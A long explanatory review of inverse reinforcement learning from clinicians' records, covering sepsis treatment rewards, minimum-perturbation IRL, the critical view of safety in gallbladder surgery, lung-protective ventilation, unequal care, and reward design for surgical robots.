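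The linear policy gave only fluids, while the additive policy gave both fluids and vasopressors, more often and at higher doses than clinicians did. The linear policy was therefore wrong every time a clinician gave a vasopressor, so it could match 74.8% of their actions only if they gave none in about three quarters of the steps or more. Action matching counts every step equally, so a policy can do well on the many routine steps and still get the most dangerous decisions wrong.

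A better choice of model wouldn't necessarily prevent reversed signs. Chang and colleagues also simulated sepsis using true rewards they wrote themselves. In one simulation, the reward was linear and a perfect expert supplied 5,000 trajectories. With a discount factor of 0.5, the linear models earned an average reward of 0.343, almost equal to the expert's 0.345, but still learned the wrong direction for blood glucose. Glucose probably had little effect on which treatment was best in that simulation. When treatment can hardly change a measurement, we can learn very little from doctors' choices of treatment about how much they care about it, which was also the intensivist's complaint about creatinine.

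### How much of the score comes from copying

Most of the 74.7% accuracy may come from imitation. During the first half of training, Chang and colleagues' method includes a term that keeps the policy close to a model trained to copy clinicians. The term's weight gradually falls to zero. When they removed the term from the additive model, accuracy fell to 12.9%, compared with about 6% for choosing among the 16 treatments at random.

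This doesn't prove that the reward is useless. The term also stabilises training, so without it the policy may have gone wrong early and never recovered. The full model still scored 74.7% even though it trained without the term for the second half. But Chang and colleagues warn that a policy can get good accuracy by copying and by stopping training early, in which case the score is mainly evidence about the copying.

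Removing the shaping term, the part of adversarial IRL meant to separate clinicians' goals from the way patients respond, lowered action-matching accuracy only from 74.7% to 74.5%. If the term works as intended, leaving it out should make the reward less trustworthy in a new hospital, but action matching barely shows this.

Yu and colleagues' random weights matched at most 24% of doctors' decisions, which is a good reason to reject them as an account of what those doctors were doing. A high match rate is much weaker evidence for a reward than a low one is against it, and it is almost no evidence when a reward with opposite signs matches equally well.

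Chang and colleagues conclude that experts need to be able to inspect and change the reward. That seems right, but their inspection compared the curves mainly with published normal ranges, many from health websites for the public. They had a clinician-designed reward for only two measurements, mean arterial pressure and lactate. Normal ranges can expose a reversed sign, but they don't show how far outside the range a patient can safely go. One of the ranges also counts a potassium level of 2.5 as normal, which most doctors would consider dangerously low.

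### Why avoided disasters leave the penalty unknown

Even if a reward has every sign right, the size of its safety penalties can be badly wrong. Suppose a risky act brings a benefit of 1 and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If the penalty for a disaster is D, the act is worth 1 − 0.01 × D on average. That is −0.01 with a penalty of 101 and −99 with a penalty of 10,000, so an agent that always chooses the best action would refuse in both cases, and the records of its actions would look identical.

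If the benefit rises to 5, the first agent accepts, because the act is worth 3.99, while the second still refuses, because the act is worth −95. So two rewards that matched every recorded decision lead to opposite choices when a more valuable treatment becomes available. The original refusals showed only that the penalty is above 100.

Maximum-entropy IRL can do slightly better, because it predicts that doctors will sometimes choose the slightly worse option when two options are close. With a penalty of 101, it predicts that they will take the risk almost half the time. If no doctor took the risk with any of 1,000 patients, a penalty that low would clearly be wrong. The table takes this reasoning further.

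| Disaster penalty | Value of the act at benefit 1 | Value at benefit 5 | Chance of no risky act in 1,000 decisions at benefit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | −0.01 | 3.99 | Almost 0 |
| 800 | −7 | −3 | 40% |
| 1,100 | −10 | −6 | 96% |
| 10,000 | −99 | −95 | Almost 100% |

Penalties of 1,100 and 10,000 fit the data almost equally well, but at a benefit of 20 they would again lead to opposite recommendations. Higher penalties always fit slightly better, so no finite penalty fits best. The penalty the algorithm reports will therefore depend mostly on the limits the programmer placed on the reward, or on when training ended.

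Doctors who never take a risk reveal less about the size of the penalty they attach to it than doctors who sometimes do, because under the model the rate at which doctors take the risk shows how strongly they object to it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that even perfect knowledge of behaviour leaves the reward undetermined at states and actions that occur with probability zero, in addition to the ambiguity that reward shaping allows. Van der Laan and colleagues' proofs assume that doctors choose every treatment with at least some minimum probability in every state, which is false when a treatment is absolutely prohibited.

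The probability of disaster is uncertain too. Doctors' decisions depend on the penalty multiplied by the probability they assign to disaster. If they believed it was 0.1%, their refusals would imply a penalty above 1,000 instead of above 100. Hospital records can't supply the true probability if nobody ever took the risk.

Researchers can set an upper limit on the penalty when doctors sometimes accept a serious risk for a large enough benefit, as they do when they give a stroke patient a clot-dissolving drug that can cause bleeding in the brain. If the doctors in the example accepted the 1% risk for a benefit of 20, their penalty would have to be below 2,000. Researchers could also ask them what benefit would justify the risk. A doctor who answered "20" would have a finite penalty, and one who answered "none" would be describing a constraint. Researchers can't distinguish between these two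 doctors using records in which the benefit never exceeded 1.

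## Whether practice that looks unsafe is error or missing context

Suppose a hospital's records show a patient who spent two hours at a MAP of 54 without treatment. The doctor may have made an error, falling short of their own standards, as in the earlier example of a doctor busy with a bleeding patient. Or the records may lack context because nobody entered the doctor's good reason for waiting. For example, the patient might have been alert, with warm hands and a lifelong history of low blood pressure. The dataset would contain the same numbers either way, so Festor and colleagues could only suggest explanations for the hazardous decisions they counted.

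When a decision looks unsafe, how researchers should correct the inferred reward depends on whether the doctor made an error or had a reason that was not recorded. Researchers should remove an error from the data or give it less weight, because it is poor evidence of what the doctor values. A decision made for an unrecorded reason is sound and should stay in the data, but researchers should add the missing information to the patient's state, or at least allow for it.

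Correcting for the wrong cause can make the inferred reward worse. In the earlier example, doctors treat 80 of 100 patients with a MAP of 55. Suppose they left the other 20 untreated because those patients looked well at the bedside. A researcher who mistakes those 20 decisions for errors and deletes them will infer that every patient at 55 needs treatment. If all 20 were instead oversights, a researcher who assumes the doctors had unrecorded reasons will infer that waiting was right for a fifth of the patients, and the resulting system may classify the next oversight as justified too.

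### A blood pressure that nobody recorded

Benac and colleagues illustrate missing context with an example. Treatment A is better for patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is better for those with high blood pressure. The doctors know each patient's blood pressure and always choose correctly. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure, so a quarter get treatment A.

If the dataset leaves out blood pressure, patients who look the same in the data get different treatments. Ordinary IRL may then infer that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. Under the exp(Q) formula, B's reward is higher than A's by ln 3, or about 1.10. A system trained on that reward would give everyone B, which is the wrong treatment for every patient with low blood pressure.

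Benac and colleagues point out that the data fit both explanations equally well, so whether someone blames the doctors or the data collection depends on which they trust more. They choose to trust the doctors and ask how much information would have to be missing for the recorded decisions to be close to optimal.

### Minimum-perturbation IRL

Their method, minimum-perturbation IRL, has two phases:

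1. Fit a single base reward to all patients with maximum-entropy IRL, using only the recorded information.
2. Freeze the base reward and give each patient a personal adjustment, called a perturbation. Search for the smallest perturbations that make the doctors' decisions probable.

The reward for patient n, in recorded condition x and under treatment a, becomes

rₙ(x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σ κ(x, μₖ) zₙ,ₖ,ₐ

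Here r̄ is the base reward, and the sum runs over the reference points μₖ, which are spread across the conditions in the data. The weight κ is 1 when the patient's condition is exactly at a reference point and falls towards 0 as the condition moves away. Each patient has their own coefficients z. If a patient's coefficient for a vasopressor is 0.5 at a reference point with a MAP of 55, giving the drug there adds 0.5 to the base reward for that patient.

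The size of a patient's perturbation is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. In an invented example, the base reward predicts an 80% chance of treatment at one reference point, but the patient's doctor waited. On Benac and colleagues' scale, the base reward favours treating by 0.42. For waiting to be 90% likely, the perturbed reward must favour waiting by 0.66, which requires a perturbation of about 1.08. If the doctor waits at similar readings all night, the same coefficients apply to every hour and are counted only once.

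The second phase needs tight limits because a flexible enough perturbation could reproduce any decision. The algorithm therefore penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them towards zero. It also penalises any change in the model's estimates for a patient with no perturbation, so an improvement in fit should come from the perturbations and not from a change to the shared model.

Benac and colleagues first tested the method in simulations where they knew what information was hidden from the algorithm. In one, an agent moved to the centre of a square and then turned left or right depending on a hidden fact. Ordinary IRL matched 67.9% of decisions in the centre and almost all decisions elsewhere. Minimum-perturbation IRL matched 99.6% in the centre, with an average perturbation of 1.2. The perturbation size was 1.1 when one hidden fact controlled two turns and 2.7 when two independent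 facts did. In these simulations, the size therefore depended on the amount of hidden information rather than the number of decisions it affected.

In a simulation of chemotherapy for a brain tumour, the perturbation rose from 0.54 to 0.91 and then to 1.65 as Benac and colleagues hid more of the patient's condition.

### Results in intensive care

The real data came from the 1,684 MIMIC-IV stays of patients with low blood pressure. Benac and colleagues ran the method three times on the same decisions, each time with a different amount of information about the patients.

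| Information available to the algorithm | Action matching, ordinary IRL | Action matching with perturbations | Average perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and features that predict treatment poorly | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Time and all 14 clinical variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

The perturbation sizes are more informative than the match rates. Adding features with little bearing on treatment hardly changed the perturbation size, as expected if the method measures missing information that matters to the decision. With all the clinical variables, the size fell by 59%. Much of the apparent inconsistency in the time-only data therefore came from hiding the patients' condition from the algorithm, not from error.

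The rise from 63.2% to 89.4% is less impressive than it looks. Benac and colleagues used 30 reference points and four treatments, so each patient has 120 coefficients. The data contain about 100,000 hourly steps, or roughly 59 per stay. The penalty keeps most coefficients small, but the model still has about twice as many for each patient as it has decisions to explain. It also learns a patient's coefficients from that patient's own treatment, so it can't estimate them for a new patient until a doctor has made some decisions. The 89.4% therefore measures how well the model can explain past decisions, and is little guide to how well it would predict new ones. The match rate was also slightly higher when the algorithm had less information about the patients, which is another reason to give it little weight.

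### Why the method can't show that doctors were right

Minimum-perturbation IRL assumes that doctors were close to optimal, so its results can't be evidence that they were. Even with all the recorded variables, the method still needed an average perturbation of 5.63. Benac and colleagues reasonably suggest that clinicians had bedside assessments or knowledge of the patient that MIMIC-IV lacks. But a doctor's habits or mistakes would also produce decisions that the base reward doesn't predict, and the algorithm would add perturbations to fit those too.

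Consistent mistakes are probably the easiest to explain away with this method. If a doctor treats one patient too late throughout a stay, a few coefficients can account for every late decision. A single slip among many good decisions is harder to explain, because a coefficient that makes the slip more probable also makes the good decisions nearby less probable. Yet habitual undertreatment is much more dangerous than a single slip, so researchers should be especially reluctant to explain it away.

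All the simulations hid information from the algorithm while the simulated experts acted nearly optimally. None of them recorded everything and had the experts make mistakes. That experiment would be fairly easy and would show how large a perturbation ordinary mistakes produce.

Benac and colleagues rightly claim only that apparent mistakes may reflect missing context. Their method also helps find decisions that need an explanation. In the chemotherapy simulation, when only time was recorded, the perturbations were large around months 3, 9 and 22, where ordinary IRL had fitted badly. A hospital could find such clusters in its own records and ask the doctors about them. But deciding whether those doctors made mistakes requires evidence from outside the treatment record, such as a video of the operation or a survey of what clinicians think they should do.

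### The critical view of safety in gallbladder surgery

Surgeons usually remove a gallbladder through small incisions, with a camera. The most feared mistake is to injure the main bile duct, which can happen when a surgeon takes it for the gallbladder's own duct. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Critical view of safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, cite rates of 0.15% to 0.36% for major injuries. To avoid them, surgeons are supposed to obtain the "critical view of safety" before cutting the duct or artery. It has three criteria:

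- The surgeon has cleared fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle between the gallbladder, its duct and the liver.
- The surgeon has separated the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver.
- Two structures, and only two, can be seen entering the gallbladder.

Surgical societies and international guidelines endorse the critical view, and surgeons seem to as well, since they nearly always report achieving it. *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation* (Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri, 2026) compared surgeons' notes with videos of 279 operations at a hospital in Tel Aviv. Three expert surgeons watched every video twice and decided by majority whether the surgeon had achieved the view. The notes recorded it in 92.5% of operations, but the experts found it in 74.2%. In the 72 operations where the experts judged that it had not been achieved, the notes recorded success in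 59 and failure in seven, and didn't mention the view in six.

Reasonable surgeons might disagree about some of those 59 cases. The experts were unanimous in only 75% of operations, and they agreed less about failures than about successes. But ordinary disagreement should run in both directions, and the notes recorded a failure in only two of the 207 operations that the experts considered successful. The Italian multicentre study *The critical view of safety during laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reports a much wider gap in an older comparison by Nijssen and colleagues, where 80% of surgeons said they had achieved the view but the videos confirmed it in only 10.8% of cases.

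Dayan and colleagues suggest that the notes are inaccurate because surgeons write them afterwards from memory, the templates assume success, and worries about lawsuits may encourage over-reporting. These causes are plausible, though the study didn't test them, and they explain the errors in the notes better than they explain what surgeons did during the operations.

Jin and colleagues collected 169 videos of operations from 124 surgeons in Sichuan, China, and 105 of the surgeons also answered a questionnaire. Software scored the videos and experts corrected its results. About 81% of the surgeons recognised the basic idea of the critical view, but only 4.8% correctly identified all three criteria. They achieved the view in 18.2% of operations with little inflammation and 9.8% of those with more. The surgeons had chosen videos they considered good to enter in a competition, so everyday results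 may well be worse.

Habit and misunderstanding were both linked to low scores. Surgeons whose usual order of steps differed from the recommended one had about 12 times the odds of a low score, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 51. Surgeons who misunderstood the second or third criterion had eight to nine times the odds. These surgeons weren't knowingly breaking a rule, and many supported the critical view without knowing exactly what it required.

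Missing context explains some failures to achieve the critical view of safety. Nassar, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving the critical view of safety in the difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, note that difficult anatomy or disease can make the view impossible to achieve. Dayan and colleagues add that a surgeon who abandons the view and removes only part of the gallbladder, or switches to open surgery, may be showing good judgement. But difficulty can't be the main explanation in Sichuan, where surgeons also failed to achieve the view in 81 of the 99 easier operations.

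An IRL algorithm would reach very different conclusions from these records. The table treats achieving the view as a single choice and applies the exp(Q) formula.

| Record | View achieved | View not achieved | Inferred reward for achieving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons' notes, Tel Aviv | 258 | 9 | 3.36 |
| Experts' verdicts on the same operations | 207 | 72 | 1.06 |
| Videos of easier operations, Sichuan | 18 | 81 | −1.50 |

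The negative value for Sichuan means that the surgeons appear to prefer cutting without the critical view, which hardly any of them would endorse. The notes are the least accurate record, but they give the reward closest to what surgeons say they value because they partly describe what surgeons think should have happened.

This makes the notes a poor source of missing context. An algorithm would need to learn when a surgeon is right to abandon the critical view, but the Tel Aviv notes recorded only seven of the 72 failures. Notes can also distort comparisons between surgeons. *Patient and surgeon predictors of achieving the critical view of safety* (2025) used operation notes and found higher success rates in emergencies and among surgeons who didn't specialise in the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. According to the paper, these groups may simply have written their notes differently. An IRL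 algorithm given the same notes could infer that emergency surgeons care more about safety.

### Lung-protective ventilation

In acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), inflamed lungs fill with fluid and the patient often needs a ventilator. Large breaths from the machine can injure the lungs further, so guidelines recommend small breaths of about 6 millilitres per kilogram of predicted body weight. Predicted weight is calculated from height and sex because lungs don't grow when a person gains weight. A major trial found that small breaths reduced deaths by about nine percentage points.

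Intensive care doctors have said for years that they follow this advice. Brunkhorst, Engel and colleagues (2008), in *Practice and perception*, sent outside specialists to a representative sample of German units. The specialists asked each director how often the unit used small breaths, then checked the charts of that day's patients. About 80% of directors answered "always" or "frequently". The team could calculate breath size for 152 patients with ARDS or a milder form of lung injury. Four of them (2.6%) had breaths of 6 mL/kg or less, and the average was 10 mL/kg.

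The audit probably exaggerates the gap, because it used the largest breath recorded in the previous 24 hours. A patient on small breaths for 23 hours would have failed the audit if the setting was high for one hour. Directors also don't adjust every ventilator themselves, so some may have been describing unit policy. Still, 80% of the patients had breaths above 8 mL/kg, which is much more than a small lapse.

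If IRL treated each German patient as a single choice, it would give small breaths, a treatment known to save lives, a reward 3.61 lower than larger breaths. That penalty is nearly as large as the one it would infer for giving the maximum vasopressor dose to patients with high blood pressure, which experts called unquestionably dangerous.

Brunkhorst and colleagues list possible reasons for the gap, including inertia, poor communication within teams, concern for patients' comfort and doubts about whether trial results apply to a particular patient. They didn't measure how much each reason mattered, but they argue that simple ignorance can't explain the gap, since the directors knew about the treatment and claimed to use it.

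The same audit shows why researchers shouldn't automatically replace records of practice with what doctors say they do. About 66% of directors reported keeping blood sugar under tight control, but only 6.2% of patients had levels in the target range. Brunkhorst and colleagues note that the evidence for tight control came mainly from one hospital's surgical patients, and that two later studies didn't find the same benefit. Some staff may therefore have had good reason to ignore the target. A system trained on records "corrected" to fit the directors' answers would have learned tight sugar control as well as small breaths, even though the evidence for small breaths is good and much stronger.

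Later studies found smaller gaps. In *Star group´ Mechanical ventilation multicentre snapshot audit and survey*, which covered seven British units, 91% of the senior staff who answered said that all patients should receive lung-protective ventilation. Patients spent 63% of the recorded time on breaths of 6.5 mL/kg or less, but this figure ranged from 0% to 92% across units. The ventilation audit included only 18 patients, so those extremes may represent one or two people.

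*Multi-factorial barriers and facilitators to high adherence to lung-protective ventilation* reports 47 interviews at three intensive care units that had a computerised protocol for small breaths. Staff at all three described 6.5 mL/kg or less as the standard starting point, but the ventilator data didn't match their accounts. Nurses said they had little influence over the settings and couldn't see what helped or hindered the use of small breaths. In *The association between resource availability and knowledge, attitudes, and practice* (2026), a national survey of intensive care directors, respondents knew the approach well and believed it improved survival. Yet more than half wrongly thought they could set plateau pressure, which staff measure during a pause in the breath. As with the critical view, more clinicians supported the practice than fully understood it.

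### When doctors don't recognise the condition

A doctor who supports small breaths for ARDS can still give a patient large ones because nobody has recognised the patient's ARDS. Bellani, Laffey and colleagues (2016) report the LUNG SAFE study in *Epidemiology, Patterns of Care, and Mortality*. It covered 459 intensive care units in 50 countries for four weeks in 2014 and found 3,022 patients who met the definition of ARDS. Clinicians recognised 51% of mild cases and 79% of severe ones. Fewer than two-thirds of patients received breaths of 8 mL/kg or less, a looser limit than the German audit's 6 mL/kg.

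Workload may be part of the reason. *Personalized Respiratory Support in ARDS*, a review, notes that in LUNG SAFE, clinicians were more likely to recognise ARDS in units with more nurses per patient. They were also more likely to recognise it in patients with pneumonia, an obvious cause, and less likely in patients who also had heart failure, which can look similar. These findings don't suggest that clinicians chose large breaths for patients they knew had ARDS.

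An unrecognised diagnosis isn't clearly either error or missing context. The doctor's decision may have been sensible given what they believed, but the belief was false. The dataset may also contain enough information to make the diagnosis, in which case the researcher knows something about the patient that the doctor didn't.

Suppose doctors recognise half of all ARDS cases, and give small breaths to 80% of the recognised patients and 20% of the others, or 50% overall. From the pooled data, IRL would infer a reward gap of zero between small and large breaths, as if doctors didn't care about breath size. From the recognised patients alone, it would infer a gap of 1.39 in favour of small breaths. Minimum-perturbation IRL would fit the pooled data by adding perturbations that favour large breaths for many of the unrecognised patients. Someone who took these perturbations for missing context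 would conclude that the doctors had seen a good reason for large breaths, when they had missed the reason for small ones.

A better solution would be to model what doctors believed. Benac and colleagues mention earlier versions of IRL that allow for mistaken beliefs, but these need some evidence of the beliefs, such as the diagnoses clinicians gave on LUNG SAFE forms. Most treatment records contain no evidence that direct.

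Bechel, Madotto and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a tool for estimating clinician recognition of ARDS*, tried to infer from treatment whether clinicians had recognised ARDS. They reanalysed 2,705 LUNG SAFE patients with ARDS and 1,261 with other causes of low oxygen. If clinicians hadn't consistently recorded ARDS, the tool checked whether the patient's breath size, given their height, was more like that of patients with recorded ARDS or patients without ARDS. It estimated recognition at 54% for mild cases, 63% for moderate and 73% for severe. These figures are close to what clinicians had reported, but that doesn't prove the tool classified individual patients correctly.

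The tool assumes that clinicians want smaller breaths for patients they recognise as having ARDS, then infers what they believed from the breath sizes. IRL does the reverse, assuming the beliefs and inferring what clinicians want. Neither can infer both from the same breath sizes, so if a clinician recognises ARDS but gives large breaths out of habit, the tool may wrongly infer that they missed the diagnosis.

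Recognition of ARDS also explains only part of the gap. Bechel and colleagues found that patients with recorded ARDS received somewhat smaller breaths, but height was a much stronger predictor.

### Unequal treatment of patient groups

Breath size in millilitres per kilogram of predicted weight should not vary with height, because predicted weight already depends on height. Yet Bechel and colleagues found that shorter patients received larger breaths by this measure, whether or not they had ARDS. Height was unrelated to how ill patients were and to whether clinicians had recorded ARDS, so neither severity nor recognition is a good explanation.

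Habit is a more likely explanation. Suppose staff set about 450 mL for everybody. For a tall man with a predicted weight of 75 kg, that is 6 mL/kg, which is what the guidelines recommend. For a short woman with a predicted weight of 52 kg, it is 8.7 mL/kg. Staff can therefore give the two patients different volumes per kilogram without intending to.

Women are shorter on average, so this habit harms them most. Brunkhorst and colleagues cite a Finnish survey in which 42% of men with severe sepsis had breaths below 8 mL/kg, compared with 15% of women. About 8% of the men and none of the women had breaths below 6 mL/kg. It is hard to imagine that a clinician would defend this pattern or that a missing bedside observation would justify it.

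Whether IRL detects such a pattern depends partly on how researchers define the action. If they define it as breath size per kilogram and include height in the state, the algorithm may infer that clinicians prefer larger breaths for shorter patients. If they define it in millilitres, the algorithm may infer a preference for 450 mL. That preference appears to treat patients equally, but a system trained on it would continue to give short patients breaths that are too large.

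Researchers have also used IRL to look directly for unequal treatment, but with less convincing results. Bovenzi and colleagues relied on inferred rewards alone to estimate differences by race and insurance among patients with low blood pressure, without separate evidence such as a review of individual cases. In their sepsis data, they think higher rewards at the end of a stay may simply reflect better treatment decisions, regardless of demographics.

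Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, propose a more direct comparison. They would train a model on the treatment of one group, such as men, and apply it to the recorded conditions of another, such as women. They would use the difference between the model's choices and the women's actual treatment as an estimate of unequal care. They prepared data on 9,306 stays from MIMIC-IV and 54,594 patients from a network of 12 hospitals in New England.

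The published results don't yet include that comparison. An earlier abstract, *Identifying Disparities in Sepsis Treatment using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), set out the same plan without results, and the 2024 paper reports accuracy only for plain imitation. Its reward also relies on a hand-written proxy that penalises death and dangerously high or low blood pressure, so even the planned IRL results wouldn't be based on clinicians' decisions alone.

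In Jeong and colleagues' plots of treatment over time, women generally received less vasopressor than men and similar amounts of fluid. The plots can't show whether the women needed less vasopressor. The planned comparison of women's treatment with a model trained on men would have a similar problem, since the two could differ either because clinicians undertreated women or because the 42 recorded features omit something relevant.

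Much depends on the repair. Suppose, for example, that doctors treat 80% of men and 70% of women with the same recorded blood pressure.

- Ordinary IRL with sex in the state infers that treatment is worth 1.39 more than waiting for men and 0.85 more for women, as if doctors cared less about protecting women.
- If researchers leave sex out, and the groups are equally large, both get a gap of 1.10. The difference disappears from the reward, although no woman has received better care.
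- Minimum-perturbation IRL assumes that the doctors were right, so it would attribute the untreated women to missing information. If the real cause was bias, the method would excuse it.

Pruning has the opposite weakness, since it would treat the lower treatment rate as the doctors' error even if the women needed less treatment. To choose between these repairs, researchers would need to know whether men and women with the same measurements looked equally ill at the bedside, which the treatment records don't show.

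### What happens when clinicians see their own figures

One way to separate error from missing context is to give clinicians the information they might have overlooked and see whether they change what they do. After a reminder, a doctor who hadn't noticed the ventilator setting, or hadn't recognised ARDS, will probably change it, while one with a good unrecorded reason for a large breath still has that reason.

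*Using real-time visualization system for data-driven decision support* (2022) reports that intensive care staff's use of small breaths improved significantly after they got a live display of data on patients with ARDS. This suggests that many of the earlier large breaths weren't deliberate choices. However, the study was retrospective, and staff may have complied partly because they knew others could see the figures. That pressure can lead a doctor to drop a justified exception, so a change in behaviour doesn't prove that the earlier practice was a mistake.

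Gallbladder surgery shows a larger change. Dayan and colleagues report that an earlier improvement programme, which used software to analyse surgeons' videos, raised the rate of achieving the critical view from 39.2% to 69.2% within three months. Under the exp(Q) formula, the surgeons' inferred reward for achieving the view would have risen from −0.44 to 0.81, so they would appear to have gone from preferring to cut without the view to preferring to obtain it first. Their opinion of bile duct injuries is very unlikely to have changed that much in three months, so most of the difference probably came from attention, knowledge and habit. The remaining 31% of operations would be a good place to look for missing context, such as inflammation that made the view impossible to achieve.

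## Whether skill learned from surgeons amounts to safety

A surgeon who mistakes the main bile duct for the gallbladder's own duct may clip and cut it neatly. A system that learns from surgeons' movements could count this as a good performance. Most surgical recordings show how well the surgeon handled the instruments, but they give much less information about whether the surgeon should have made the cut.

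### What surgical recordings contain

Many studies of surgical skill use JIGSAWS, a dataset from eight surgeons who did practice tasks on a bench with the da Vinci, a robot controlled from a console. Hu, Ranne and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection and real-time skill assessment for suturing in robotic surgery*, describe its suturing data as video plus 76 motion measurements, taken 30 times a second. The measurements cover the position, angle and speed of the instruments and hand controls, and how far each gripper is open. They do not include force, although some other systems have force sensors.

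These data leave out the surgeon's intentions. If a surgeon considers dissecting close to a duct and decides not to, the recording shows only the route taken. If the surgeon stops to ask a colleague for advice, it shows only that the instruments stopped moving.

Researchers lose more information when they turn video into labels. In *End to end AI system for surgical gesture sequence recognition*, Li, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026) divided prostate operations into gestures lasting about two seconds each, such as peeling tissue or placing a clip. When both hands were busy, the annotators labelled only the dominant hand's main gesture. The researchers then kept the ten most common gestures, which made up 97% of the total, and dropped the rest because there were too few examples to train on. One of the dropped categories was idle time, which may include moments when a surgeon was deciding whether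 to cut.

### Rewards inferred from movements

Li and Burdick (2017), in *A Function Approximation Method for Model-based High-Dimensional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred a reward from the JIGSAWS surgical recordings of experts tying knots, passing needles and suturing. When they applied the model to the other operators, its error was lower for those with intermediate experience than for novices. They concluded that the method could evaluate a doctor's proficiency, and suggested an alarm that would sound whenever a doctor did something unusual.

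This method measures how closely an operator resembles the experts, so, like pruning, it can't distinguish a careless departure from a careful one. Because the model's state contained only the robot's positions and speeds, its reward couldn't penalize getting close to a duct. The bench tasks also had no duct to avoid.

Krishnan and colleagues' SWIRL, published in 2019, divided a long task into steps and used IRL to infer a separate reward for each. Karimi, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery*, point out that SWIRL assumed the demonstrations were optimal and all followed the same order. In real operations the order often varies, for example when a surgeon has to deal with bleeding before going on.

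Karimi and colleagues dropped both assumptions and learned a reward from ranked demonstrations instead. Their robot had to find the point where a flap of tissue was attached and cut it free with an electrically heated tool. No surgeon demonstrated the task. A program generated the movements by sending the tool to random places and sometimes to an attachment point, and a hand-written formula ranked them:

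reward at each moment = 1 / (d² + ε)

Here d is the distance from the tool to the nearest attachment point, and ε is a small number that keeps the reward finite. A movement ranks higher if the tool spends more time very close to an attachment point, whatever it passes through on the way. The learning algorithm received only the ranking of each pair of movements, not the formula.

In simulation, the resulting policy succeeded about 80% of the time on two tasks, compared with 85% and almost 90% for policies trained directly on the formula. It also did much better than imitation. On pieces of beef, the real robot succeeded in five of seven trials and stopped just short of the attachment in the other two. The learned policy only guided the tool to the right place, and a hand-written side-to-side motion did the cutting.

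This is good evidence that an algorithm can recover a ranking rule from comparisons, but the rule was about distance, and nobody asked surgeons whether the movements were safe. Such omissions are common. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 220 studies and found that fewer than 3% of the applied ones included explicit safety constraints, formal verification and evaluation in line with regulations. It found no report of an RL-trained robot operating autonomously on a living person.

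### Scores based on expert ratings

Surgeons can set the standard by rating one another's work. The best-known scale is the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS). For JIGSAWS, a cardiac surgeon used a modified version to score each trial from 1 to 5 on six items: respect for tissue, needle handling, time and motion, flow of the operation, overall performance and quality of the final product. The Global Evaluative Assessment of Robotic Skills (GEARS) is a similar scale for robotic surgery, with items such as depth perception, efficiency and force sensitivity.

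Respect for tissue is the OSATS score closest to a safety judgement, but if a developer used the average of all six scores as a reward, high scores on the other five could easily outweigh a low one for tissue. A trial with a 1 for respect for tissue and a 5 for everything else averages 4.3, while a trial with a 4 for everything averages 4.0, so the reward would favour the trial in which the surgeon damaged the tissue.

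Hu and colleagues trained seven models to predict the cardiac surgeon's scores. Predictions from the models that used video correlated with the scores at above 0.8 when the training data included other trials by the same operators, and at above 0.6 for new operators. The models that used only motion data did worst. One likely reason is that torn tissue is obvious on video but may hardly affect the instrument's motion.

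With only one rater, it is impossible to tell how far the scores reflect that surgeon's personal standards. Evidence on whether raters agree is mixed. Karimi and colleagues cite research in which untrained people's ratings of basic robotic tasks closely followed those of experts. But *RAUL* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites research on ureteroscopy, in which a surgeon passes a thin flexible scope up to the kidney, where crowd ratings of videos correlated poorly with experts' ratings. Reviewing the videos also didn't reliably distinguish expert surgeons from others. The Tel Aviv experts disagreed about the critical view of safety in a quarter of operations.

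Because of these problems, the *RAUL* study measured movement directly. Ten surgical residents explored model kidneys, and software calculated the smoothness, length and duration of each scope's path. The measures differed significantly between residents with more and less experience. They are much more consistent than human ratings, but they depend even less on what the instrument nearly touched.

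### A smoother movement that passes closer to a duct

The *RAUL* study calculates smoothness from jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes:

roughness = ln[(T⁵ / D²) × ∫ |jerk|² dt]

T is the movement's duration, D is the path length, and a lower result means smoother motion. Suppose a surgeon has to move an instrument between two points 40 mm apart, and the edge of a duct lies 1 mm to one side of the midpoint.

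One surgeon moves straight across in a two-second sweep, with the least jerk possible. Another takes a detour that reaches 15 mm out on the side away from the duct, and stops halfway for two seconds to check the anatomy. Each half of the detour is 25 mm long and takes 1.5 seconds.

| | Straight path | Detour with a check |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 2 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Path length | 40 mm | 50 mm |
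| Roughness | 6.6 | 11.9 |
| Closest distance to the duct | 1 mm | 13 mm |

The straight path scores better on all three measures of skill. An expert rater might well agree, since the movement looks confident and usually damages nothing.

Now suppose that small errors move the instrument sideways with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm. The straight path would then touch the duct about 2.3% of the time, and the detour almost never would. If the reward deducts one point per second, the straight path scores three points higher, so a penalty for touching the duct would have to exceed about 130 points to reverse the choice. IRL could in principle infer such a penalty from surgeons who take the detour, but only if the data include the position of the duct.

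Smoothness also depends on the patient. In *Quantifying surgical complexity*, Tindal, Ballo and colleagues (2026) studied 54 videos of robotic gallbladder removal and called a case complex if an important step took much longer than that surgeon's average. In complex cases, the gallbladders were more inflamed and the smoothness measures differed during dissection around the duct and artery. For example, normalised speed was 0.24, compared with 0.35 in standard cases. Since the study defined complexity by duration, some of the difference may come from longer recordings. Tindal and colleagues suggest using these measures to detect when a surgeon is struggling and may need help. That seems better than using them as a reward, which would penalise slow, careful work on an inflamed gallbladder.

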